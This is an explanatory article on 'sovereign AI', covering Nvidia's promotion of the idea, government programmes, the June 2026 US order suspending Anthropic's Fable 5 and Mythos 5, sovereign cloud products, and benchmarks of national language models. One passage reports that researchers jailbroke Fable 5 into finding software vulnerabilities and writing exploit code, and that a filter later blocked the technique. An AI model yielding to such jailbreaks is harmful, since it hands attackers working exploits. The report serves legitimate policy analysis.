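# Sovereign AI: Jensen Huang, national governments and the arguments for and against

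## What "sovereign AI" means and how Jensen Huang and governments spread the phrase

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should be able to produce or control the artificial intelligence it uses, with its own infrastructure, data, models and staff. Since late 2023, governments in Europe, Asia and the Middle East have cited it as a reason to spend money on data centres and on AI models for their own languages. The phrase is famous mostly because of Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips AI runs on, and led it for 33 years. He made his whole case for sovereign AI while he was chief executive. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would fill in while the board looks for a successor.

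### The AI stack, and how much of it has to be domestic

An AI system depends on several industries, known in the field as the AI stack. Energy is at the bottom. Chips come next, then the data centres and cloud services that house the chips and rent out their use. These run the models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of data to produce text, images or predictions. The applications people use are at the top.

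Chips and data centres supply compute, the processing power for training and running models, and most countries have very little of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Europe has about 5%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). If both sources are right, the rest of the world has about 5%.

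So almost any country that wants sovereign AI starts out renting or importing most of the stack, and people who use the phrase disagree about how much of that has to change. CSET quotes two different definitions. The World Economic Forum's is about cutting "reliance on foreign AI technologies" by building up a country's own. IBM's is about the ability of a nation, or just an organisation, to control its stack, which a bank with good contracts could arguably do without owning any chips.

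Nvidia published its own definition of sovereign AI on 28 February 2024, which VentureBeat quotes as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". The definition doesn't specify where the chips in that infrastructure must come from. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the company's 2026 pitch, which includes an example from India. By Nvidia's account, the Indian platform Sarvam runs entirely on domestic infrastructure, and it also uses Nvidia's processors. This is consistent with Nvidia's definition but at least a problem under the Forum's.

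The U.S. government uses the term most loosely, to mean that a country has a say over how it uses foreign technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes an American offer that lets the partner country decide how to configure its AI systems and which rules govern them. The advanced chips, the cloud and the frontier models (the most capable at a given time) stay American or under American control.

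Having the machines inside the border doesn't settle whether an AI system is sovereign either. VentureBeat reports that G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, operated the first of its Condor Galaxy supercomputers while it was in the United States. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots). The servers are on the customer's premises, but CSET points out that the customer still depends on Chinese technology.

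CSET argues for "partial sovereignty". Since every real stack is a hybrid, it says, policymakers should ask which layers a state wants to hold and which it is content to import, rather than choose between a fully closed national system and a fully open one. The Tony Blair Institute similarly argues that no country can be fully sovereign on AI, and that a government that tries to control all of its infrastructure risks ending up weaker. This seems right as a description, since even the United States, with three quarters of the compute, has a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign supply chains.

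Because sovereignty is a spectrum, a minister can call almost any new data centre sovereign and be partly correct. A useful test of any scheme is which layers the country would still have if its foreign suppliers withdrew. Few of the speeches that made the phrase popular address this.

### Who said it first

The phrase appeared in the press about nine months before Huang used it with investors. In *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, Jang (2025) collected all 485 articles in the Nexis Uni news database that contained "sovereign AI" up to 19 April 2025. The earliest ran on WalesOnline, a Welsh news site, on 22 February 2023, and the phrase then spread from Britain to the press in India, South Korea, Germany, Australia and France, among others.

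The Welsh news site WalesOnline may well have been reporting on a paper about British technology policy by Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader. On the same day, Coast FM's *Is the UK equipped for a smarter, more streamlined, silicon-clad future?* (2023) covered the two men's call for Britain to "discover its place in this new world". The link to WalesOnline is a guess based only on the shared date.

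A press count can show when a phrase appeared in print and roughly where it spread, but not who had the idea. It leaves out the same idea under other names, such as "data sovereignty", which has its own scholarly literature, some of which Jang cites. It also leaves out private conversations between salespeople and ministers. Nvidia had been talking to governments for years by then. According to Tarre, its AI Nations programme, which helps countries build up AI industries and train staff, goes back to 2019. The sample is also small, at fewer than twenty articles a month worldwide.

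Jang also makes the stronger claim that Nvidia played a central role in "shaping and amplifying" the term as the company turned towards selling to governments. Nvidia very plausibly amplified the term, but it is harder to establish from 485 news articles that the company also shaped it. Jang's short paper doesn't break the articles down by speaker or year, so the claim rests on Jang's own reading of them. The other main finding is that governments celebrated autonomy while the chips, the licences and the software that coordinates the machines remained under American control, and that public discussion mostly left this out.

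### Huang's case, from the 2023 earnings call to Berlin

Huang brought the phrase to investors on Nvidia's November 2023 earnings call, using it to explain demand. The Biden administration was then restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and analysts had reason to wonder who else would buy them. Huang said the number of sovereign AI clouds was "really quite significant" and named Sweden, Japan and India. Kress added that Nvidia was working with the Indian government and with Infosys, Reliance and Tata, and that the French cloud provider Scaleway was building regional capacity. She called sovereign AI a "multi-billion dollar opportunity" over the next few years.

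Huang's core argument on that call, as VentureBeat reported it, was that a country's data, language and culture are raw material. If a foreign company collects them, trains a model on them and charges for access, the country is buying back a processed version of something it gave away. He said people were realising that they couldn't let somebody else "resell AI back to them".

He expanded on this in a February 2024 interview with VentureBeat, where he described the AI factory, Nvidia's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. The factory takes in data and produces tokens, the small units of text or image that a model generates. The interviewer asked why the factory has to be inside the country if data can be kept safe anywhere in the world. Huang replied that there was "no reason to let somebody else come and scrape your internet", and that national libraries hold a great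 deal of material that nobody has yet put online. That is a fair argument about who should get to use a nation's data, but it hardly addresses where the computers should be.

Shilpa Kolhatkar, who ran the AI Nations programme, said the early ChatGPT was trained mainly on Western sources and a limited set of languages, and that countries elsewhere wanted models suited to their own language and customs. She also acknowledged that small countries could pool their efforts, as the Nordic states were doing, which loosens the link between sovereignty and a single state. Kate Edwards, a consultant on geopolitics in the games industry, told VentureBeat that "sovereign" was a dangerous term because it ties the technology to nationalism and puts it in the same category as nuclear weapons.

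Huang made his best-known statement of the case on 12 February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He told an audience from 150 countries that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog. When Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, asked what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, Huang said he would build infrastructure, which was "not that costly" and "also not that hard." He said the first step would be to turn the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model. Caulfield gives no figure for the cost.

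Nvidia later edited this post. Caulfield's original headline was "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". In the later copy, which advertises the company's Berlin conference of October 2026, the headline is "Every Country Needs AI", and "AI adapted for each country" replaces "sovereign AI" in the text. Huang's quotes, which never included the phrase "sovereign AI", are unchanged. Nvidia added no explanation of the edit. The company went on using "sovereign" in its annual report and on its earnings call that August, so the edit doesn't show a retreat from the term.

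The idea reached the centre of European politics in June 2025, when Huang toured London, Paris and Berlin, announcing partnerships and telling his hosts how little AI infrastructure they had. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders*, a Reuters report, attributes his warm reception to Europe's growing unease about depending on a few American technology companies. Huang still argued that each nation should develop its own AI because languages, knowledge and cultures differ by region. But Reuters also reported that Nvidia wanted to make sure countries seeking independence would still rely on its technology. Jang's sample of press coverage had ended two months earlier, so the finding that the press skips over this dependence may already have been going out of date.

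Pascal Brier of Capgemini, a consultancy that works with both Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral, told Reuters that the largest American cloud companies were spending $10 billion to $15 billion a quarter on infrastructure, while Mistral had raised just over $1 billion since its founding. "There will always be a gap," he said. Businesses that used Mistral's models mostly used them alongside American ones.

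By September 2026 Huang's advice had become more selective. IANS's *Countries must build their own AI capacity* (2026) reports his conversation with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Huang described AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and said each country should decide which layers to invest in: "You don't have to develop all of them." He advised countries to buy AI off the shelf wherever they could and build as much as they needed to, because "you can't outsource all of your intelligence to somebody else".

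Next to Dubai this is a modest programme. In 2024 a national language model was the first thing Huang would have built. In 2026 models were one layer of five, and a country could decide to leave them to others. Part of the difference is clarification, since in Dubai he had talked about data, models and infrastructure and hadn't asked anyone to start making chips. His reasons moved as well. Culture and data carried most of the argument in the early speeches, whereas in Chapel Hill he compared AI infrastructure to water, roads and electricity and talked about researchers, students, industries and start-ups. (Kress had already given investors the economic version in 2023.)

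Huang said countries could choose their layers, but in the same conversation he also said that "every single country needs to build infrastructure". The two remarks don't quite fit together, because infrastructure, the layer where Nvidia's chips go, is one of the five.

The last round of the campaign was a tour of Europe in October 2026, which *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026) describes. Huang announced investments in four start-ups in France and five in Britain, shouting "I am giving you money!" from a stage in London. In Sweden he unveiled a supercomputer backed by the country's big industrial companies. In Germany he urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz to go easy on regulation, arguing that there is nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive. At the Berlin conference on 21 October he presented a data centre in a container-like box, which he said would cut setup time from months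 to days. Nvidia also offered a "sovereign" package of its own chips and a new family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt.

Nvidia had invested roughly $10 billion in European start-ups and partners over the past year, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That figure has been attached to the tour, but the tour accounts for only some of it.

### What Nvidia earns from it

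Nvidia (2026) states in its annual report that sovereign AI revenue "more than tripled to over $30 billion" in the financial year that ended in January 2026. The previous year's figure must therefore have been about $10 billion or less. The growth exceeded what Kress suggested in 2023 when she called sovereign AI a "multi-billion dollar opportunity". Nvidia's total revenue for the year was $215.9 billion, according to its results (Nvidia, 2026), so sovereign customers brought in about 14% of it.

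Nvidia decides which sales count as sovereign, and its more recent reporting makes their share harder to track. Fortune (2026) reports that on the August 2026 earnings call, Kress grouped sovereign customers in one segment with regional cloud companies, businesses that run AI on their own premises, and data centres cut off from the internet. That segment brought in roughly $40 billion of the quarter's $89 billion in data centre revenue, and the giant cloud companies supplied the rest. It isn't clear from these figures how much of the $40 billion came from sovereign projects.

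Governments that regard AI as a national necessity would also be steadier customers for Nvidia than the smaller cloud companies that borrow billions to buy its chips, Basu explains. Investors had begun to doubt whether those companies could repay their debts, and to ask how much of the demand was circular, with Nvidia helping to finance its own customers. VentureBeat names the chip designers AMD and Cerebras as other beneficiaries of the same kind of government demand.

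Huang can still be right that countries need computers even though he sells chips. But his claims about the cost carry little weight without independent figures, and some of Nvidia's claims about control also need independent evidence. According to Tarre's summary, Nvidia told governments in 2026 that a model hosted and operated at home can be subject only to local law. That may be true of running the model, but the supply of new chips remains subject to American export rules wherever they are installed.

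### How governments took it up

Governments adopted the phrase with different emphases. CSET sorts their motives into national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control of sensitive data and critical systems) and soft power, and finds that India has several of these motives at once. The table lists the post each official held when they spoke.

| Government | Who spoke, and when | What they said | Programme and money | Source |
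|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Omar Al Olama, minister for AI, February 2024 | "We completely subscribe to that vision" | National language models and compute; a data centre that an arm of Dubai's state utility agreed to build with Nvidia | Caulfield |
| France | Emmanuel Macron, president, June 2025 | AI infrastructure is "our fight for sovereignty" | A Mistral data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips in its first phase | BNN Bloomberg |
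| Germany | Friedrich Merz, chancellor, June 2025 | An "important step" for digital sovereignty | An AI cloud platform from Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom | BNN Bloomberg |
| United Kingdom | Keir Starmer, then prime minister, June 2025 | Britain should be "an AI maker and not an AI taker" | £1 billion of public funding for compute | BNN Bloomberg |
| India | The government's IndiaAI Mission, from 2024 | "Tech sovereignty" | More than 100 billion rupees for shared compute, data sets, start-ups and skills | IANS, CSET |
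| United States | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, September 2026 | Other governments have "got to build the data centers" | The American AI Exports Program, which offers partners American technology | IANS, Lawfare |

The second-to-last column mixes public budgets with company projects, so the amounts are hard to compare. The projects do share a supplier, Nvidia, which is a named partner in the Emirati, French and German ones. CSET lists Nvidia processors among the parts of the stack that India imports, along with cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. South Korea belongs on the list too. Jang counts it among the first countries where the phrase caught on after Britain, and Basu names it among the places where Nvidia is helping to build a national AI industry.

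France has gone furthest in asking for a preference for local suppliers. In November 2025 Macron called for a European preference in public purchasing. He also asked for sovereignty criteria in the European Union's choice of sites for its "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for which the EU had announced $20 billion. He said that China had Chinese exclusivity, the United States had an American preference, and only Europe had "a non-European preference de facto". Singapore's national strategy, by contrast, treats connection to global networks as a strength. The country concentrates on open models for South-East Asian languages and relies on American and Chinese firms for much of the rest.

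The American position is odd because many of the other countries pursuing sovereign AI want more independence from the United States. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios, adopted the language of sovereign AI around the time of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and offered to help other countries build sovereign capabilities with American technology. The offer fits the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which aims to export everything from chips to applications as a package and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Kratsios's offer has some merit, since most countries can't make advanced chips, and a partner that runs American systems under its own rules has more control than one that buys a subscription.

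*The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that the offer is based on a misunderstanding of what its customers want. Many governments are pursuing sovereignty as a hedge against Washington, in case it changes the rules, restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage, and a stack that is still ultimately under American control doesn't protect them from those risks. The offer might have seemed a sensible compromise in a more stable period, but Washington was making it during tariff disputes with its own allies.

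## Control and security: what market surveys and a cut-off of access show

The security argument for sovereign AI is that a government should own the AI its hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on. A country that rents AI from abroad can lose it overnight, and a foreign court may be able to obtain the data the country sends there. This argument doesn't depend on language or culture, the main themes of Huang's early speeches. It became much easier to make in June 2026, when the United States cut its allies off from two of the world's most capable models.

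"Control" can mean at least four things to a government: where the data is stored, whose law applies to it, who can switch the service off, and whether the government could replace the supplier if it had to. The first two differ because an American company can store data in Frankfurt and still receive an order from an American court. Companies that market sovereign AI mostly promise local data and local law, but the June case was about who could switch the service off.

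### The June 2026 order

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

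Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to immediately bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

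The government didn't publish the order, but Reuters saw the letter. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) relays Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could obtain the models and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's big investors, had triggered the order. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

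Anthropic thought this far too little to justify a recall. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set by statute. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

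Anthropic was not a neutral tester. But The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reports that Katie Moussouris, an authority on software vulnerabilities who read the Amazon paper, also thought the techniques were mainly useful to defenders. The government still had reason to worry about the underlying model. The same article quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

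David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a different account of the lead-up. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also describes an older quarrel, in which President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Economist suggested that export controls were simply a convenient way to hurt the company, with foreigners as collateral damage. That explanation should worry allies more than the official one, because it would mean they can lose access over a quarrel they have no part in.

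Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce withdrew the order. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports the conditions of the withdrawal from a second letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed.

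### How the allies responded

The order exempted no allies, not even Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. The Economist reported that it had also locked out Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic said the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

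The British government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. It adds that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work. Some probably did, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so it's hard to believe that anything vital ran on it yet. The same order against a model that had been in use for two years would do far more damage.

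The European Union negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, then lost the offer within days. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, learned that it could no longer join Glasswing. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. It wasn't clear how Anthropic decided who could keep the preview.

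The leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, happened to meet in Évian, France, the following week. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington saw the danger in such models, but called the reaction "strictly nationalist". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he also said that he had pleaded forcefully for access, and that France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the order, which is hard to reconcile with Macron's account. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider.

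Officials in Brussels were both offended and alarmed. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson on technology sovereignty, said it would be hard to name a partner that deserved more trust. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the "kill switch" showed that sovereignty had never been an abstract concern.

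Most of these governments first asked to have the American models back, and treated building at home as insurance. Macron's talks at Évian were about releasing the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke of a mutual interest in using the best models safely. These priorities seem realistic for countries with no model of the same class, but they fall some way short of the independence that "sovereign" suggests.

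### How often this might happen

This case shows that Washington has been willing to cut off access even for friendly countries, and that a cut-off can come without warning and through no fault of the customers. One case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the order's likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department sends such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner. Export specialists also told Reuters that the order's legal basis was questionable, because users access a model remotely and nobody ships it.

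Helen Toner of CSET thought a ban like this couldn't last, because American AI companies employ so many foreigners that it would stop their own research. This is a good argument against a repeat of the June order as written, but it doesn't apply to a narrower order that exempted company staff, which could still cut off allies.

Later events suggest that the episode wasn't isolated. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit its next release to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, but chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, CNBC reported that the two companies would need government approval for their lists of partners for their most sensitive models, though a White House official told CNBC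 that participation was voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* includes both accounts.

Britain then lost access a second time when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the AI Security Institute for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites the Financial Times as saying that Anthropic declined to submit the model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the decision to the White House, which had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials. The administration had reversed the order by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

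British officials lost access twice in four months, and both times the US administration relented within weeks. June's interruption affected every customer, while September's concerned testing before release. Two cases under one administration can't support a forecast, but so far the threat looks more like repeated short interruptions than permanent exclusion. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the unpredictability itself as the problem, for investors as well as for security. A hospital or ministry that can't predict when it will have access has a reason to want a fallback, even if every outage is short.

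### What the sovereign products change

Many companies will sell a government such a fallback. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed public announcements by five American companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI) and, less systematically, the offerings of smaller firms around the world. As of June 2026, they found Nvidia "AI factories" in 25 countries, including Ecuador and Vietnam, and 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for foreign governments.

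The researchers counted projects by label. They included an Nvidia project only if the company or a partner called it an AI factory, and left out ordinary clusters of the same chips. The counts don't show how large each site is or who would win a dispute over it. CSET's estimate of a three-quarters American share is a better guide to the balance of computing power. HAI also takes money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and one of the researchers consults for Google. The findings are more credible because they don't flatter the donors, although the donors presumably don't mind the advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American suppliers.

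Nvidia and OpenAI sell very different things as "sovereign" AI. Nvidia offers countries a complete data centre of their own, often in partnership with the national telephone company, plus software and open-weight models to run on it. OpenAI offers local versions of ChatGPT, data storage inside the country and, in about half of the 18 projects, a link to its Stargate data-centre programme. Six of the projects are only about education. OpenAI's models are proprietary, so it doesn't offer countries a model of their own. It had already shelved Stargate UK by the time of the survey, which shows that a supplier can withdraw for its own reasons.

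Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete in the sovereign cloud market, which has three types of service. In the lightest, the American company owns and runs everything, and software controls keep the data in the country. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers hold their own encryption keys outside its cloud, which makes the data harder to read. But American law still applies to the company. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an implicit admission that such an order could come.

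In a stronger type, a local firm runs the service using the American company's technology. France has two such firms. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs on Google's cloud, and Bleu, a French joint venture, runs on Microsoft's. This arrangement is meant to keep data out of reach of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers less legal protection because Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, although only EU residents operate it.

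The third type is a cloud with no connection to the supplier's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. Its main customers are defence and intelligence agencies. It should keep working if the supplier cuts off access, and it is the only one of the three types whose design directly addresses that risk. The researchers didn't map these clouds because governments keep many of them secret. The researchers also mention doubts about how isolated some of them are.

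They conclude overall that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence, and that some may deepen it. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's platform would find it expensive to move to AMD or Intel later, partly because it would have to rewrite much of its code. Buying from smaller firms doesn't avoid dependence either, since every one in the survey relied on some foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, plans an Australian model in Australian data centres but uses Nvidia's chips.

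Critics call this "sovereignty washing". The label is fair when a company implies independence and delivers only local storage, but it is less fair to the products as a class. Many gave local developers their first access to advanced chips, and keeping medical or tax records under national law has some value even if the service can still be shut off from America.

### A national data centre beside a rented model

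Suppose a government runs an open-weight model in its own data centre, using Nvidia chips and a copy of the weights stored on its own disks. One of its ministries also rents a frontier model from an American company, which processes the ministry's data inside the country. Both arrangements keep the data in the country, but they are vulnerable to different threats, as the table shows.

| Threat | State-owned centre, open-weight model | Rented frontier model |
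|---|---|---|
| An American court demands the data | No American company holds the data, so the court has nobody to order | The provider may have to comply, wherever the data sits |
| Washington bars foreigners from the provider's model | Keeps running | Stops, perhaps within hours |
| Washington stops sales of new chips to the country | Keeps running, but can't grow or replace worn-out chips | Keeps running if the provider has chips elsewhere |
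| The developer stops publishing or offering the model | The old copy still works, but no successor arrives | The ministry has to move to another model |
| The state wants a new supplier | Changing the model is fairly easy, changing the chips is expensive | Possible, but the closest rivals are also American |

The June order would not have affected the state-owned centre, provided that nothing in it needs the supplier's permission to keep running and that the state has the staff to maintain it. Its weak point is the supply of new chips. Losing that supply does harm more slowly than losing a running service, which is an emergency from the first day. The centre would keep its existing capacity while everyone else's grew. Restrictions on chips can also cause problems before a centre opens, as when American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A government that fears only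 a chip embargo might do better to rent.

A harder problem is that Washington controls both the models and the chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked whether an administration that had just refused allies access to Fable 5 would sell them enough advanced chips to train an equivalent. His point weakens the case for trying to match the American models more than the case for keeping a decent fallback, which needs far fewer chips.

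The fallback would also be a weaker model. This may not matter much for drafting, translation or searching documents. It does matter in cyber defence, because closed models are still the best at reasoning about exploits, according to RUSI, although open ones have been catching up. A country with its own data centre would have kept its ordinary services in June but still lost Mythos, the model its security agencies most wanted. Customers who rented also had a fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, but only because Commerce had not restricted it.

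### What partial control buys

Defenders of sovereign AI can accept nearly all of this. They reply that partial control gives a country time and bargaining power, and that no serious advocate was promising full independence. Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar view. They define sovereignty as the capacity to "shape and negotiate dependencies", and recommend open models and selective domestic capacity over trying to own everything.

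The claim about time is the stronger one. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and almost any working substitute would have outlasted it. Even after a permanent cut-off, a government with its own running data centre would have months or years to find another supplier, while one that rents computing capacity might have only an evening.

The evidence on bargaining power is mixed. American cloud providers feared losing European customers, so they built sovereign versions of their services that cost more and are harder to run. There is much less evidence of bargaining power over Washington. The administration refused Britain outright in June, and the ban ended after Anthropic had added a filter and accepted Lutnick's conditions. Britain did regain access for its testers in October, but the asset it used in lobbying for this was an institute that The Economist calls the world's leading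 body for testing new models, not a data centre.

The Economist offers a historical parallel that favours the defenders of sovereign AI. Britain shared its early nuclear research with the United States during the Second World War, and in 1946 Congress cut off cooperation with every foreign country, including Britain. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown it could build its own bomb. But if that is how countries regain access, they need something close to the capability Washington is withholding, and a data centre running someone else's published model doesn't provide it.

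## Language and duplication: what tests and costs of national models show

A government that runs a foreign open-weight model in its own data centre still depends on the developer's choices about how to train it. Defenders of national models say that such a model will be clumsy in the local language and will often get local law and customs wrong. For example, it might answer a Jakarta tenant's question about eviction using Californian law. The usual objection to national models is that dozens of governments will each pay to rebuild something they could often download for free.

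There is a good technical reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar scripts. Before a model can process a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, and it cuts these scripts into much smaller pieces. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, measured this in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), its report on a family of models for South-East Asia. The tokeniser of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models produced about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the tokeniser of an earlier SEA-LION model. A document in those languages therefore uses up far more of the amount of text a model can handle at once, and costs more to process on a rented model that charges by the token.

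### Three routes and their costs

The most expensive route is to train a model from scratch, starting from random weights. Switzerland did this with Apertus, a project led by two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, on a public supercomputer. The larger of its two models has 70 billion parameters, or weights. South Korea's government will invest 4.7 trillion won in a more ambitious project, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Of that, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest is for training data. Participating companies must match the government's money.

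The second route is to take a foreign open-weight model and train it further on local text. AI Singapore did this with Nemotron 3, and its report gives enough detail to estimate the computing cost roughly. The final runs for two models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, took about 13,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $53,000 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The estimate leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and the cost of creating Nemotron, which Nvidia had already paid. Even if the true cost was a hundred times higher, it would be a tiny fraction of the Korean budget. Huang's remark in Dubai that AI infrastructure was "not that costly" is much easier to defend for this kind of project than for a frontier model.

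A government can also adapt a rented model by supplying instructions and local documents with each question, or by paying for extra training where the provider sells it. This costs almost nothing at first, but the bill grows with use, the provider keeps the weights, and the government has no protection against a cut-off like the one in June 2026.

Korean developers mostly choose the second route. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports a count of the 1,845 models they published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August. About 49% were based on Chinese models, 36% on American ones and 15% on Korean ones. The compilers attribute the Chinese models' appeal to low cost and adaptability. These developers evidently didn't think they needed a Korean foundation model to build a product for Koreans.

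### How national models do in local languages

The Swiss and Singaporean developers each tested their models against foreign open-weight models in 2026. The table shows some of their results. Higher scores are better, but scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Task | National or regional model | Foreign model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Switzerland | Apertus 1.5 70B: 69.8 | Gemma 4 31B: 77.8 | Xu and colleagues |
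| Swiss government texts, English to German | Apertus 1.5 8B: 83.3 | Gemma 4 31B: 83.4 | Xu and colleagues |
| News, German to Sursilvan Romansh | Apertus 1.5 8B: 62.2 | Gemma 4 31B: 45.5 | Xu and colleagues |
| Seven South-East Asian languages, all tasks | SEA-LION 120B: 63.4 | Nemotron 3 Super: 49.3 | AI Singapore |
| Burmese, all tasks | SEA-LION 120B: 31.4 | Nemotron 3 Super: 5.0 | AI Singapore |
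| Indonesian, all tasks | SEA-LION 120B: 73.1 | Nemotron 3 Super: 70.8 | AI Singapore |

The Swiss result counts against the simplest version of the argument. Google's Gemma 4, with less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus, scored higher on knowledge of Switzerland. So did Qwen3.5, a model of similar size to Gemma from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scored 74.3. In German, French and Italian, which have plenty of text online, the smaller Apertus translates government documents about as well as Gemma.

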